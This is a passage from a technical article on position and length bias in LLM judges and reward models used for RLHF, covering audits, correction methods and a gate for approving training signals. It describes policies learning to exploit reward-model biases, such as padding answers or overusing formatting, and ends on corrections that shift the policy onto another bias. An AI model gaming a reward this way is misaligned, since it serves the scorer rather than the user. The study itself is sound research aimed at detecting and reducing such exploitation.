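The formula describes an ideal policy, and real training may stop well before reaching it. The formula also compares two particular answers, not the average length of everything the policy writes. If the reference model wrote the shorter answer 100 times as often as the longer one, a 20-fold increase in the longer answer's relative odds would still leave the shorter answer five times as common. How much average length grows depends on how strongly length is associated with reward across all the answers the reference model might write.

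The calculation also assumes that the answers are equally good and that length simply adds to the reward. If the shorter answer were better by 0.3 reward units, the quality gap would cancel the length bonus. A reward model may favour moderately longer answers but penalise very long ones, as the annotators in *Cheems* tended to do.

Some training methods also rescale the rewards, which changes the role of the bonus. A common approach writes a group of answers to each prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage,

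$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has four equally good answers, and the two longer ones each get a bonus of 0.01. Their advantages are +1, and those of the shorter answers are −1. A bonus of 1.0 would give exactly the same advantages. Even a tiny length bias can therefore determine the direction of training when the answers don't differ in anything else that the reward model measures.

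Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, took stored groups of answers, adjusted their rewards for length, and counted how many advantages changed sign. With graded rewards, 11.7% changed sign, compared with an average of 0.3% when the same rewards were reduced to two values, like pass or fail. The length adjustment was a correction favouring shorter answers, but an unwanted bonus for length would enter the calculation in the same way.

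### Length growth in training

Since the early years of RLHF, researchers have reported that models' answers grow longer with training. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on human preferences and found a strong correlation between length and reward. Like the correlations from audits, this one doesn't separate length from quality. They then trained a language model on that reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. When a user asked for a sentence containing the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine", the model wrote one sentence before this training and two afterwards, with the proverb tacked on at the end.

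Park and colleagues found that DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, has the same problem. They trained a small model on two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. The chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue dataset and 8% longer in the summary dataset. But the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any answer in the datasets.

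Smaller KL penalties produced longer answers, as the formula predicts. But the penalty limits the policy's total drift from the reference model, not length in particular. When Park and colleagues added a separate term for length, some models with a small KL penalty moved further from the reference model than those with a large one without writing longer answers.

Recent models' outputs still grow longer during training, but by less. Weng and colleagues trained two models for 1,000 steps on 13,000 open-ended prompts with a Skywork reward model. Average output, including any reasoning before the answer, grew by about 10%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork models they tested on mathematics gave padded answers lower scores, so penalizing length on one task doesn't guarantee shorter answers on others.

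Weng and colleagues also trained versions with a correction for length. These produced outputs about 32% shorter and kept 98% to 102% of the average improvement in benchmark scores. Most of the extra length therefore wasn't needed for the gains, even though a 10% increase in length could by itself reflect more thorough work.

The scores also moved in different directions. GLM-4.7-Flash's scores rose from 28.3 to 60.2 on difficult prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing, both judged by GPT-4.1. Its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop on IFBench. Length may not be the cause, but a team that looked only at the judged benchmarks would have missed the decline.

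### How little biased data it takes

A few biased labels can be enough to change a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied formatting, which, like length, is a property of the answer. They took a preference dataset, removed every example that contained the format they were testing, and added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had the format.

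They then tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that also differed only in format.

| Share of biased data added | Formatted answer wins, lists | Formatted answer wins, bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. But the researchers had removed everything else that contained the format, so these pairs were the only evidence about it in the training data, and their labels were all consistent. In an ordinary dataset, lists appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect. The effect would probably be even smaller for length, since nearly every pair contains some evidence about it. The result shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a few hundred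 consistent labels, but not that 0.7% biased data would have the same effect in every dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the bias carried over to trained policies. Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used many lists and much bold text, used more of both after DPO, even when the reward model had been trained without biased pairs. The increase in bold text was larger when the reward model had learned to favour bold, and both increases were larger when it had learned to favour both formats.

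A second experiment started from a model that used less formatting and compared training methods using the same reward model. Offline DPO, which labels all the answers once before training, increased the bias the least. Online DPO, which repeatedly collects and labels new answers from the updated model, reached about the same level of bias after a third of the prompts and then exceeded it. PPO, which scores new answers throughout training, also produced more bias than offline DPO. An audit of the original labels can therefore underestimate the bias of a policy trained online, because each round of training produces more of the answers that the reward model scores highly.

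### The missing experiment on position bias

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of position bias on the final policy. The derivations for random and fixed order show how the bias affects the labels, and the experiments with corrupted labels show what wrong labels can do to a model. Nobody seems to have connected the two by training otherwise identical policies on labels that differ only in how answer order was assigned.

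Several papers come close to measuring how position bias affects a trained model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that score answers with a rubric and finds that reordering the criteria changes the top-ranked answer on about a quarter of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. The paper leaves the effect on model training for future work. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* says that randomising the order of answers during reinforcement learning reduces position bias in the policy's training, but its supporting analysis compares the accuracy of judges, not policies trained with and without randomisation.

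A judge's benchmark score isn't enough to tell whether training on its labels will make a model worse. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can stay accurate on a benchmark while policies trained on its labels get worse.

A direct experiment would have one judge label the same pairs of answers from two models three times: in random order, with one model's answers always first, and with that model's answers always second. The researchers would then train copies of the same starting model on each set of labels, with several random seeds, and test them on tasks with checkable answers. If training on the two fixed-order sets pushed the copies towards different models' styles, position bias would be the cause. To measure how much random order harms training, the researchers would need a fourth set of labels in which an independent source chose the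 winner of every pair where the judge's choice changed with the order.

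## Correcting or filtering a signal that fails

A judge that fails an audit can still be useful. Position bias and length bias need different corrections. For position bias, the team can query the judge in both orders and change how the two verdicts are turned into a label, or train the judge to be less sensitive to order.

### Dropping flips, marking ties or averaging

In the running example, the judge picked the same winner on 320 of 400 pairs and changed its pick on the other 80. The team can label such data in four ways.

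| Rule | Calls per pair | Labels from 400 pairs | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, in random order | 1 | 400, of which 80 depend on the order | A fifth of the labels are noise |
| Ask twice and drop flips | 2 | 320 | Mostly close pairs |
| Ask twice and mark flips as ties | 2 | 400, of which 80 are ties | Any lean towards one answer on those pairs |
| Ask twice and average the probabilities | 2 | 400 soft labels | Some of the strength of each preference |

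Dropping flips costs the most per label. To end up with 400 labels, the team needs 500 pairs and 1,000 calls.

Marking a flip as a tie keeps the pair, but a tie still affects training. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for X minus its score for Y, and let $p$ be the label, from 0 (Y wins) to 1 (X wins). The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

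and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. For a score difference of 0.8, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.69, so a tie ($p = 0.5$) gives a slope of 0.19 and pulls the two scores together. A coin-toss label gives a slope of −0.31 half the time and 0.69 the other half, which also averages 0.19. A tie therefore has the same average effect as a random label but adds no noise. Dropping the pair has no effect on the scores.

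Removing that noise may not be worth the second call. Suppose a team can afford 800 calls to estimate the win rate between two evenly matched models. Judging 400 pairs in both orders gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while judging 800 pairs once each in random order gives 1.8 points. If the judge's verdicts are repeatable, judging more pairs once is better whenever the flip rate is below 50%. Judging each pair in both orders makes more sense when new pairs are expensive or when the team wants to know which labels are unreliable.

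Averaging across the two orders adds information only if the judge outputs probabilities. Two opposite verdicts average to one half, which is a tie. But if the judge gives X a 90% chance when X comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so the label still favors X even though the verdict flipped.

The average understates the preference, as the comparison with DIAL showed. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids this. In the noisy threshold model, the log-odds of X are $d + b$ in one order and $d - b$ in the other, so their average is exactly $d$. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, and their average of 0.90 corresponds to a 71% chance. A probability very close to 0 or 1 can dominate this average, so the team should cap extreme values.

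### How RLAIF labeled its data

An early example of averaging comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) that first appeared in 2023. The paper used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and counted how often each model chose the same slot after the summaries were swapped.

| Labeler | Same slot in both orders | Slot favored in those cases | Net slot preference | Agreement with people |
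|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, 94% of the time | 8 points to the first | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, 91% of the time | 9 points to the second | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time | 27 points to the second | 62.7% |

The rates were probably higher on the training data, because for this test the researchers kept only summaries on which human annotators had expressed a confident preference, and those pairs were easier than average.

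To make a label, the researchers had the model explain the strengths of the two summaries, then took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as its verdict. They repeated the process with the summaries reversed and averaged the two results. A label might be 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. They trained a reward model on these soft labels with the loss given above. Lee and colleagues estimate that labeling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation, so a second call is affordable.

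Even the labels from PaLM 2 XS were good enough to train on. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 L. Adjusted for length, both figures were 59%. A labeler that flips on more than half of its pairs when the order is swapped can still provide a useful signal if its labels average both orders. The researchers didn't train a policy on labels from a single order, so how much the averaging contributed is unknown.

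The length adjustment also shows that averaging leaves length bias uncorrected. The policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, against 132 for the starting model, and the adjustment removed more than half of its win rate's margin above 50%.

### How dropping flips can concentrate length bias

Dropping pairs whose label flips when the responses swap positions can leave a dataset in which length predicts the label better than before. In the threshold model, a pair passes this filter if the perceived gap between its responses is larger than the position bias. A length bias widens that gap on some pairs, which helps them pass.

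Suppose the true quality gaps between paired answers are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and position bias shifts the gap the judge perceives by 0.5. In half of the pairs, the answers are equally long. In the other half, one answer is longer, and the judge adds 1 to its perceived quality.

When the lengths are equal, the verdict flips for gaps between −0.5 and 0.5, so the filter keeps half of the pairs. When one answer is longer, its perceived advantage runs from 0 to 2 and the verdict flips only below 0.5, so the filter keeps three quarters. Pairs of unequal length therefore make up 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 60% of the pairs it keeps.

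| | One verdict in random order | After dropping flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a length gap | 50% | 60% |
| Longer answer chosen in those pairs | 87.5% | 100% |
| Longer answer truly better in those pairs | 50% | 66.7% |
| Wrong labels in those pairs | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong labels in equal-length pairs | 25% | 0% |
| Wrong labels overall | 31.3% | 20% |

The filter improves label accuracy, but it also removes every pair in which a shorter answer beat a longer one. Before filtering, these made up one in eight of the pairs with a length gap, and all of them were labeled correctly. Every remaining error favors the longer answer.

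A reward model that used only length on these pairs would learn an advantage of ln(0.875/0.125) = 1.95 for the longer answer from the unfiltered labels. After filtering, the advantage would have no finite optimum, because increasing it always lowers the loss. Marking the flips as ties keeps the longer answer's average label at 87.5%, so the advantage stays at 1.95.

These numbers come from an extreme case, but the team can simply compare how often the longer answer wins before and after filtering. If longer answers win much more often after filtering, the team can switch to ties or soft labels.

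Stricter filters discard even more. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1,000 pairs of Chinese writing samples in both orders and kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the known preference both times, which was half of them. Claude scored the first sample higher about 60% of the time, so if there were no ties, its preference must have changed with the order on at least a fifth of the pairs.

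### Training a judge to be consistent

A team that controls the judge's weights can try to train the judge to flip its verdict less often when the answers swap places. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B as a judge on 22,000 synthetic pairs whose better answer was known. In one version, the judge saw both orders of each pair and earned a reward for each correct verdict. In another, it earned a reward only if it was right in both orders, so always choosing the same slot earned nothing.

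The researchers tested both versions on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers.

| | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Average accuracy over both orders | 58.8% | 58.3% |
| Right in both orders | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| Right in one order only | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| Wrong in both orders | 21.5% | 27.3% |

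The last two rows follow from the reported accuracies. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate, because the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose slightly more than the share it got right in both. A label from a single random order would be correct about as often under either reward, but the errors under the stricter reward would be more repeatable, which is a disadvantage if they correlate with a feature such as length.

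On JudgeBench, the stricter reward lowered the flip rate from 27.7% to 26.0% and raised consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4%. With 350 pairs, changes this small could be due to chance. The main benchmark scores that Whitehouse and colleagues report for the 8B model match those of the version without the stricter reward, so the best-known J1 results may not include it.

The paper also reports results for a judge of the same size trained to score each answer separately. It scored the correct answer higher on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 58.5%, again almost the same.

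ByteDance researchers built consistency into the loss instead. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a judge to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. Each training batch contains both orders, and a symmetric loss penalizes disagreement between them:

$$\big(p(\text{yes} \mid X, Y) - p(\text{no} \mid Y, X)\big)^2.$$

If the judge gives X a 90% chance in one order and 60% in the other, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The researchers multiply the penalty by 0.1 before adding it to the ordinary loss, so it has little influence on a single pair. They kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the positions.

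On pairs that resembled the training data, the judge's accuracy was 68.3% in one order and 68.4% in the other, and averaging the two orders raised it to 69.5%. The judge must still have flipped on some pairs, because averaging can't change the accuracy of a judge that picks the same winner in both orders. On less familiar pairs, the accuracies were 74.4% and 70.5%. The paper doesn't report a flip rate or a comparison without the symmetric loss, so the effect of the loss is unknown.

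The same judge then supplied rewards for training a policy, with its probabilities averaged over both answer orders, so an answer compared with an identical copy gets exactly 0.5. The policy scored 52.3 on the company's internal tests, against 50.9 for one trained with a conventional reward model, but the two training methods also differed in ways unrelated to order.

*Writing-Zero* adjusts the training updates according to which slot the judge has been favoring. If 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch go to the first slot, correct choices of the first slot get a weight of 0.8 and correct choices of the second get 1.2. Training on both orders brought the average share of verdicts for the first slot close to 50% without these weights, and adding them reduced the variation from batch to batch. It is unclear whether the weights reduced flips, because Jia and colleagues don't report a flip rate.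 They also don't report a separate effect on accuracy.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without correct answers or human labels. The judge evaluates each pair eight times, and the method combines the balance of these verdicts with the labels the judge produced in earlier rounds. The judge earns a reward for agreeing with the result, plus a small bonus if its written critique resembles the others. The reward does not compare verdicts across the two orders of a pair.

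Even so, the method seems to have reduced flips. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, while its ordinary accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 80.3%. If the ordinary accuracy is close to the average over both orders, the flip rate fell from about 18% to 12%. Conventional reinforcement learning with human labels left the flip rate at about 17%. On JudgeBench, the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 50.0% to 56.1%.

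The cause of this improvement is unclear. Rewarding agreement within one order could also reinforce position bias, so a team using this method should run a swap test after training.

### Calibrating length after scoring

The simplest length correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character or word. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the correction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that a score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length, and they estimate the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of answers of about that length.

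Suppose answers of around 2,000 characters score 1.5 on average and answers of around 1,000 characters score 0.9. If one long answer scores 1.8 and one short answer scores 1.4, the long answer leads by 0.4. But the average difference at those lengths is 0.6, so after calibration the short answer leads by 0.2.

The full method replaces the simple averages with a smooth curve. At each length, it fits a straight line, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to unusual scores. The reward model needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 3.1 points, and the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

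Huang and colleagues also tested the effect on trained policies. They had each starting model write five answers to about 60,000 prompts, used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, and trained the model with DPO. These are the results with one of their two reward models:

| | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
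| Llama-3-8B, answer length in characters | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, average on eight benchmarks | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, answer length in characters | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, average on eight benchmarks | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The win rates come from an LLM judge and are adjusted for length, so they aren't independent of the problem under study. The eight benchmarks, which include mathematics and general knowledge, are a better check. DPO lowered the scores in every case, but calibration prevented about two thirds of the loss for Llama and two fifths for Gemma. The fixed penalty prevented nearly as much, so most of the benefit came from having any correction for length.

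### When longer answers really are better

Post-hoc calibration assumes that longer answers are no better than shorter ones on average. If longer answers are better, the method removes some of the reward they deserve.

The two judges from the earlier example of 1,000 pairs show the drawback. The longer answer is better in 60% of the pairs. Suppose a correction lowers the longer answer's log-odds until each judge picks it half the time. Calibration does roughly this when it gives all lengths the same average reward.

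| Judge | Correction | Right when the longer answer is better | Right when the shorter answer is better | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without length bias | None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Without length bias | Equal wins for long and short | 73% | 85% | 78% |
| With length bias | None | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| With length bias | Subtract the length pull of 0.90 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| With length bias | Equal wins for long and short | 72% | 84% | 77% |

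Forcing an even split gives the unbiased judge a bias against length. It also makes the biased judge less accurate than it was uncorrected, because it subtracts 1.23 when the true length bias is 0.90. The right amount to subtract is the length bias at equal quality, which the team can estimate with quality labels or a length-exchange test.

Pooling prompts can add to the error. Huang and colleagues fit one curve to the answers to all prompts, so its slope partly reflects the type of request, as a pooled correlation does. Applying that slope to two answers to the same request can subtract too much. For cases where length and quality are related, they add a constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to remove, but a team using the method still has to choose its value.

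### Fitting the bias during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* builds the correction into the reward model. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up a length bias. They then train a small network that sees only an answer's length and learns to produce values that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, the reward model's loss has two parts:

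$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|.$$

The reward model's training loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with the size of the correlation between the reward $r$ and the small network's prediction $\hat r$. This trains the reward model to predict preferences without following the length pattern. The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, because the pattern changes as the reward model improves.

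The fitted curves support the decision not to assume a linear relationship between length and reward. Reward rose steadily with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest, much like annotators' preferences in *Cheems*. A fixed penalty per word would therefore undercorrect short answers and overcorrect long ones.

The researchers also used the corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO and to pick the best of eight answers. They report higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers in both uses.

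On human preference data, the corrected model was less accurate when people had chosen the longer answer and more accurate when they had chosen the shorter one, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* argues that this doesn't mean the model became worse at judging quality, because a rule that always picks the longer answer would be right on every pair where people chose the longer one. That is true, but overcorrection produces the same pattern, as the table of the two judges shows. People chose the longer answer in about 58% of pairs in this dataset, close to the 60% in the example. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare answers of equal quality or use labels that don't depend on people's preference for length.

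### Adding counterfactual pairs

A team can also change the training data so that length no longer predicts the label. For each pair with a known better answer, the team writes a short and a long version of each answer, as in the length-exchange test. It then adds two pairs to the data, both with the better answer labeled as preferred. In one pair the better answer is long and the worse one is short, and in the other the lengths are reversed.

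The longer answer wins in exactly half of these added pairs, so a reward model can't reduce its loss by using length alone. The pairs also supply examples in which a short answer beats a long one, which dropping flips removes. Unlike a penalty, they still let the reward model score a long answer higher when its content is better.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a few hundred pairs taught reward models to prefer a format. Correcting length bias would probably take more. The team should also keep its audit pairs out of the training data, or the next length-exchange test will measure how well the model has learned those pairs.

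The quality of the rewrites limits this method. If shortening an answer removes a necessary step, the shortened answer is still labeled as better, and the reward model learns to ignore missing steps.

### Corrections that overshoot

A fixed length penalty is the easiest correction to get wrong, because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character, so an extra 1,000 characters lowered the score by one point. They used each reward model to rank chatbots and compared the result with the ranking from length-controlled AlpacaEval. The penalty was too strong for InternLM2-7B, where it lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.89 to 0.72, and too weak for Eurus-RM-7B, where it had almost no effect.

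Curating training data to discourage verbosity can also overcorrect. This may explain why several newer reward models penalized verbose correct answers in the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues. A policy trained with one of these models may learn to leave out steps that a user needs.

The length a user needs depends on the request. A single correction for all prompts treats 150 unnecessary words about the Cold War the same as 150 words that explain a proof. After correcting a signal, the team should check its accuracy separately for each type of task, using both pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is. It should also test for other biases, since a reward model that can no longer use length may rely on another shortcut.

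## Deciding whether a signal may be used in training

A team sets a gate by deciding, before it sees any audit results, which results would lead it to use the signal, correct it or refuse it. Deciding in advance matters because a team that wants to start training can usually find a reason to accept the results once it has seen them.

### The steps of the gate

1. Name the intended use: what the signal will label, how software will assign the order of the answers, and how training will use the labels.
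2. Fix the measures, the limits, the sample size and the rule for ties. Choose the slices, which are groups of pairs, such as coding or writing, that must each pass.
3. Draw the audit sample from the data that the signal will label.
4. Run the tests and calculate a 95% interval for each measure. Compare the worse end of the interval with the limit.
5. Accept the signal, accept it with a named correction, or refuse it. A correction counts only after it passes a retest on new pairs.
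6. Record the model version, the prompt and the raw replies. Repeat the audit when the model or the prompt changes.

The third step matters because a judge can pass on one kind of data and fail badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unremarkable flip rate on MT-Bench, but it flipped on most of the news summary pairs in Zhang and colleagues' *BayesJudge*. If a team approved this judge for summaries based on its MT-Bench result, the training signal would mostly reflect the order in which the summaries were shown.

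Comparing the limit with the worse end of the interval keeps a judge from passing a small audit by luck. If a judge flips on 3 of 40 pairs, its flip rate is 7.5%, but the interval extends to about 20%. Under a 10% limit, this judge fails, and the team has to collect more pairs before approving it.

A newer or larger judge needs its own audit. Yang and colleagues found that moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8% but barely changed it on another dataset, PandaLM (77.9% and 76.9%). The direction of a bias can also differ between judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first writing sample, while the judge that Jia and colleagues trained for the same project at first favoured the second.

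*Reliability without Validity* warns that hosted models can also change without a new version number. A team can watch for this by regularly sending the judge the same 100 pairs. In the running example, about 6 verdicts should differ from the originals by chance, so 15 changes would be a good reason to repeat the full audit.

The record should include the judge's raw replies because the script that reads them can add its own bias. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment in which two judges debated each verdict, and their script counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. They hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how often this happened.

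### Deriving limits from tolerable harm

Researchers have not established a flip rate or length effect that is safe for every use. A team can instead decide how much harm it would tolerate and set its limits for both measures from that.

If a team queries each pair once in random order, about half of the pairs that would flip get wrong labels, so if it accepts 5% wrong labels from this cause, it should limit the flip rate to 10%. If it queries both orders and marks flips as ties, those errors disappear, and the limit depends on how many pairs it can do without. Randomising the order needs no extra queries and is better than keeping a fixed order and limiting the net slot preference.

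For length, the limit depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. If the team will let training multiply the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by at most $k$, the largest acceptable length effect is

$$h_{\max} = \beta \ln k.$$

The table uses $k = 2$, which lets the odds double. The last column gives the number of length-exchange flips needed to keep the 95% interval within the limit, even if the flips divide evenly between longer and shorter answers and the estimated length pull is zero.

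| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Largest acceptable length effect | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 3,200 |

If swapping the lengths changed the winner on 10% of pairs, an audit would need 8,000 pairs to observe 800 flips. With a weak penalty, an audit of ordinary size can't show that the length effect is small enough. These limits assume that training reaches its theoretical optimum. It often doesn't, so a team might reasonably choose a looser limit and measure how the policy's answers change during training.

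### A decision on the running example

Suppose the team wants the judge to label 40,000 pairs of answers for a reward model and will later train a policy with $\beta = 0.5$. Before the audit, the team sets the limits in the table. These limits are examples, and another team could justify different ones.

| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, if the team queries one order | 10% | 20% | 16% to 24% | Fail |
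| Flip rate, if the team queries both orders | 30% | 20% | 16% to 24% | Pass |
| Winner changes when the lengths change places | 15% | 30% | 24% to 36% | Fail |
| Length pull | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.47 to 1.14 | Fail |

Because of position bias, the team can use the judge only if it queries each pair in both orders. The upper end of the interval, about 24%, is well above the limit for single queries but below the 30% of pairs the team will accept as ties. Labelling will then take 80,000 calls instead of 40,000, and about 8,000 pairs will become ties.

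The judge clearly fails on length, because even the lower ends of both intervals are above the limits. The team set a limit for each length measure because the length pull, like the net slot preference, can be close to zero when a judge favours long answers on some pairs and short ones on others. The 15% limit allows for the 6% of verdicts that change at random.

The team can't use these labels yet, but it doesn't have to abandon the judge. If the judge outputs probabilities, the team can subtract the estimated effect of length from the judge's log-odds, then test the corrected signal on pairs that weren't used to estimate the correction.

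The retest needs more pairs than the original test. Suppose the corrected signal changes its winner on 8% of pairs. With 200 pairs, that is 16 flips. If 9 go to the longer answer and 7 to the shorter, the length pull is 0.13, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.62. The correction may have worked, but the upper end is still above the limit. With 800 pairs and a split of 34 to 30, the pull is 0.06 and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.31, so the signal passes. The team should choose the larger sample in advance, because if it keeps adding pairs until the result passes, it will sometimes approve a correction that hasn't worked.

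### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

In June 2026, *Reliability without Validity* proposed a short list of checks to complete before deploying an LLM judge, called the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It asks teams to:

- report agreement with the reference labels after correcting for chance;
- query both orders and report the net slot preference;
- repeat each query at least three times at temperature 0 with caching off;
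- use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers;
- check that the net slot preference is below 0.10, or 10 points, if test-retest reliability is above 0.95.

The protocol takes few resources to run and would catch a judge that gives the same biased verdict every time, but it has several gaps as a way to screen training data.

The protocol's only limit on position bias applies to highly repeatable judges. Repeatability is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the running example, 6% of repeat verdicts differ, and about 50% would differ by chance, so alpha is about 1 − 0.06/0.50 = 0.88. This is below the threshold of 0.95, so the limit does not apply to this judge.

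If the limit applied, the judge would pass with a net slot preference of 5 points, even though it flips on a fifth of the pairs. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure. MiniMax M2.7 had a net preference of 2.0 points on MT-Bench but a flip rate of 18.1%. Random variation may explain more than half of those flips, but a label that changes at random is no more useful than one that changes with the order.

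The paper doesn't base the 0.10 limit on how much harm the bias would cause. If a team always showed a new model's answer first, a judge at the limit would give the new model a 60% win rate against an equally good rival. The protocol also checks only a point estimate against the limit. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and picks the first slot both times for 18 pairs and the second slot both times for 2. Its net preference is 8 points, which passes, but the 95% interval extends to about 12 points, above the 10-point limit.

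The protocol has no test for length. The paper recommends that judge validation "no longer foreground verbosity bias", because the correlations it reports between length and verdict are near zero. Those correlations still need checking. The recommendation also rests on one measure, one judging prompt and one benchmark, and the researchers caution against applying the finding to other prompts and tasks. The protocol would not detect the length bias of the judge in the running example.

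A limited search of research papers found no developer that publishes fixed limits on both position bias and length bias that a signal must meet before it is used in training. The search didn't cover developers' own websites or news coverage, so such limits may exist.

Some papers on training do report similar measurements. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used LLM judges to rank answers from five models, with the order randomised for every call. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons, and the researchers considered this preference too weak to explain their main ranking. Both results are net figures, so they don't show how many individual verdicts depended on position or length.

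### Scalar reward models and existing human data

For a scalar reward model, the team should mark the swap test "not applicable" instead of "passed", and apply the position limits to the people or the judge that labelled its training data. The length limit $h_{\max}$ applies directly, because it is in the units of the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 0.07, so a reward model that adds 0.3 for a longer version of the same answer is at about four times the limit.

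The team also has to check the scale of the scores after a correction. If a correction halves every difference in reward, the reward model ranks all answers as before, but the policy behaves as if the penalty strength had doubled. Benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal the change. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting the spread of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after any correction.

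An existing human dataset is harder to approve, because the team can't ask the same people again. Suppose it has 10,000 comparisons with one verdict each, and the log shows that software randomised the order. The team can calculate the net slot preference but not the flip rate. A net preference of 6 points implies that at least 12% of verdicts would change if the order were reversed, which is over the 10% limit. A net preference of 1 point implies only that at least 2% would change, so the team can't conclude that the dataset is within the limit.

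If nobody recorded the order of the answers, the team should not approve the dataset until it has paid several new raters to judge a sample of the pairs, with half the raters seeing each order. Those raters may differ from the original ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about the existing labels.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

*Reward Bias Substitution*, a May 2026 paper by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, makes the main objection to any gate of this kind. It argues that scores on a fixed audit sample can't be used to distinguish a successful correction from one that causes the policy to exploit a different bias.

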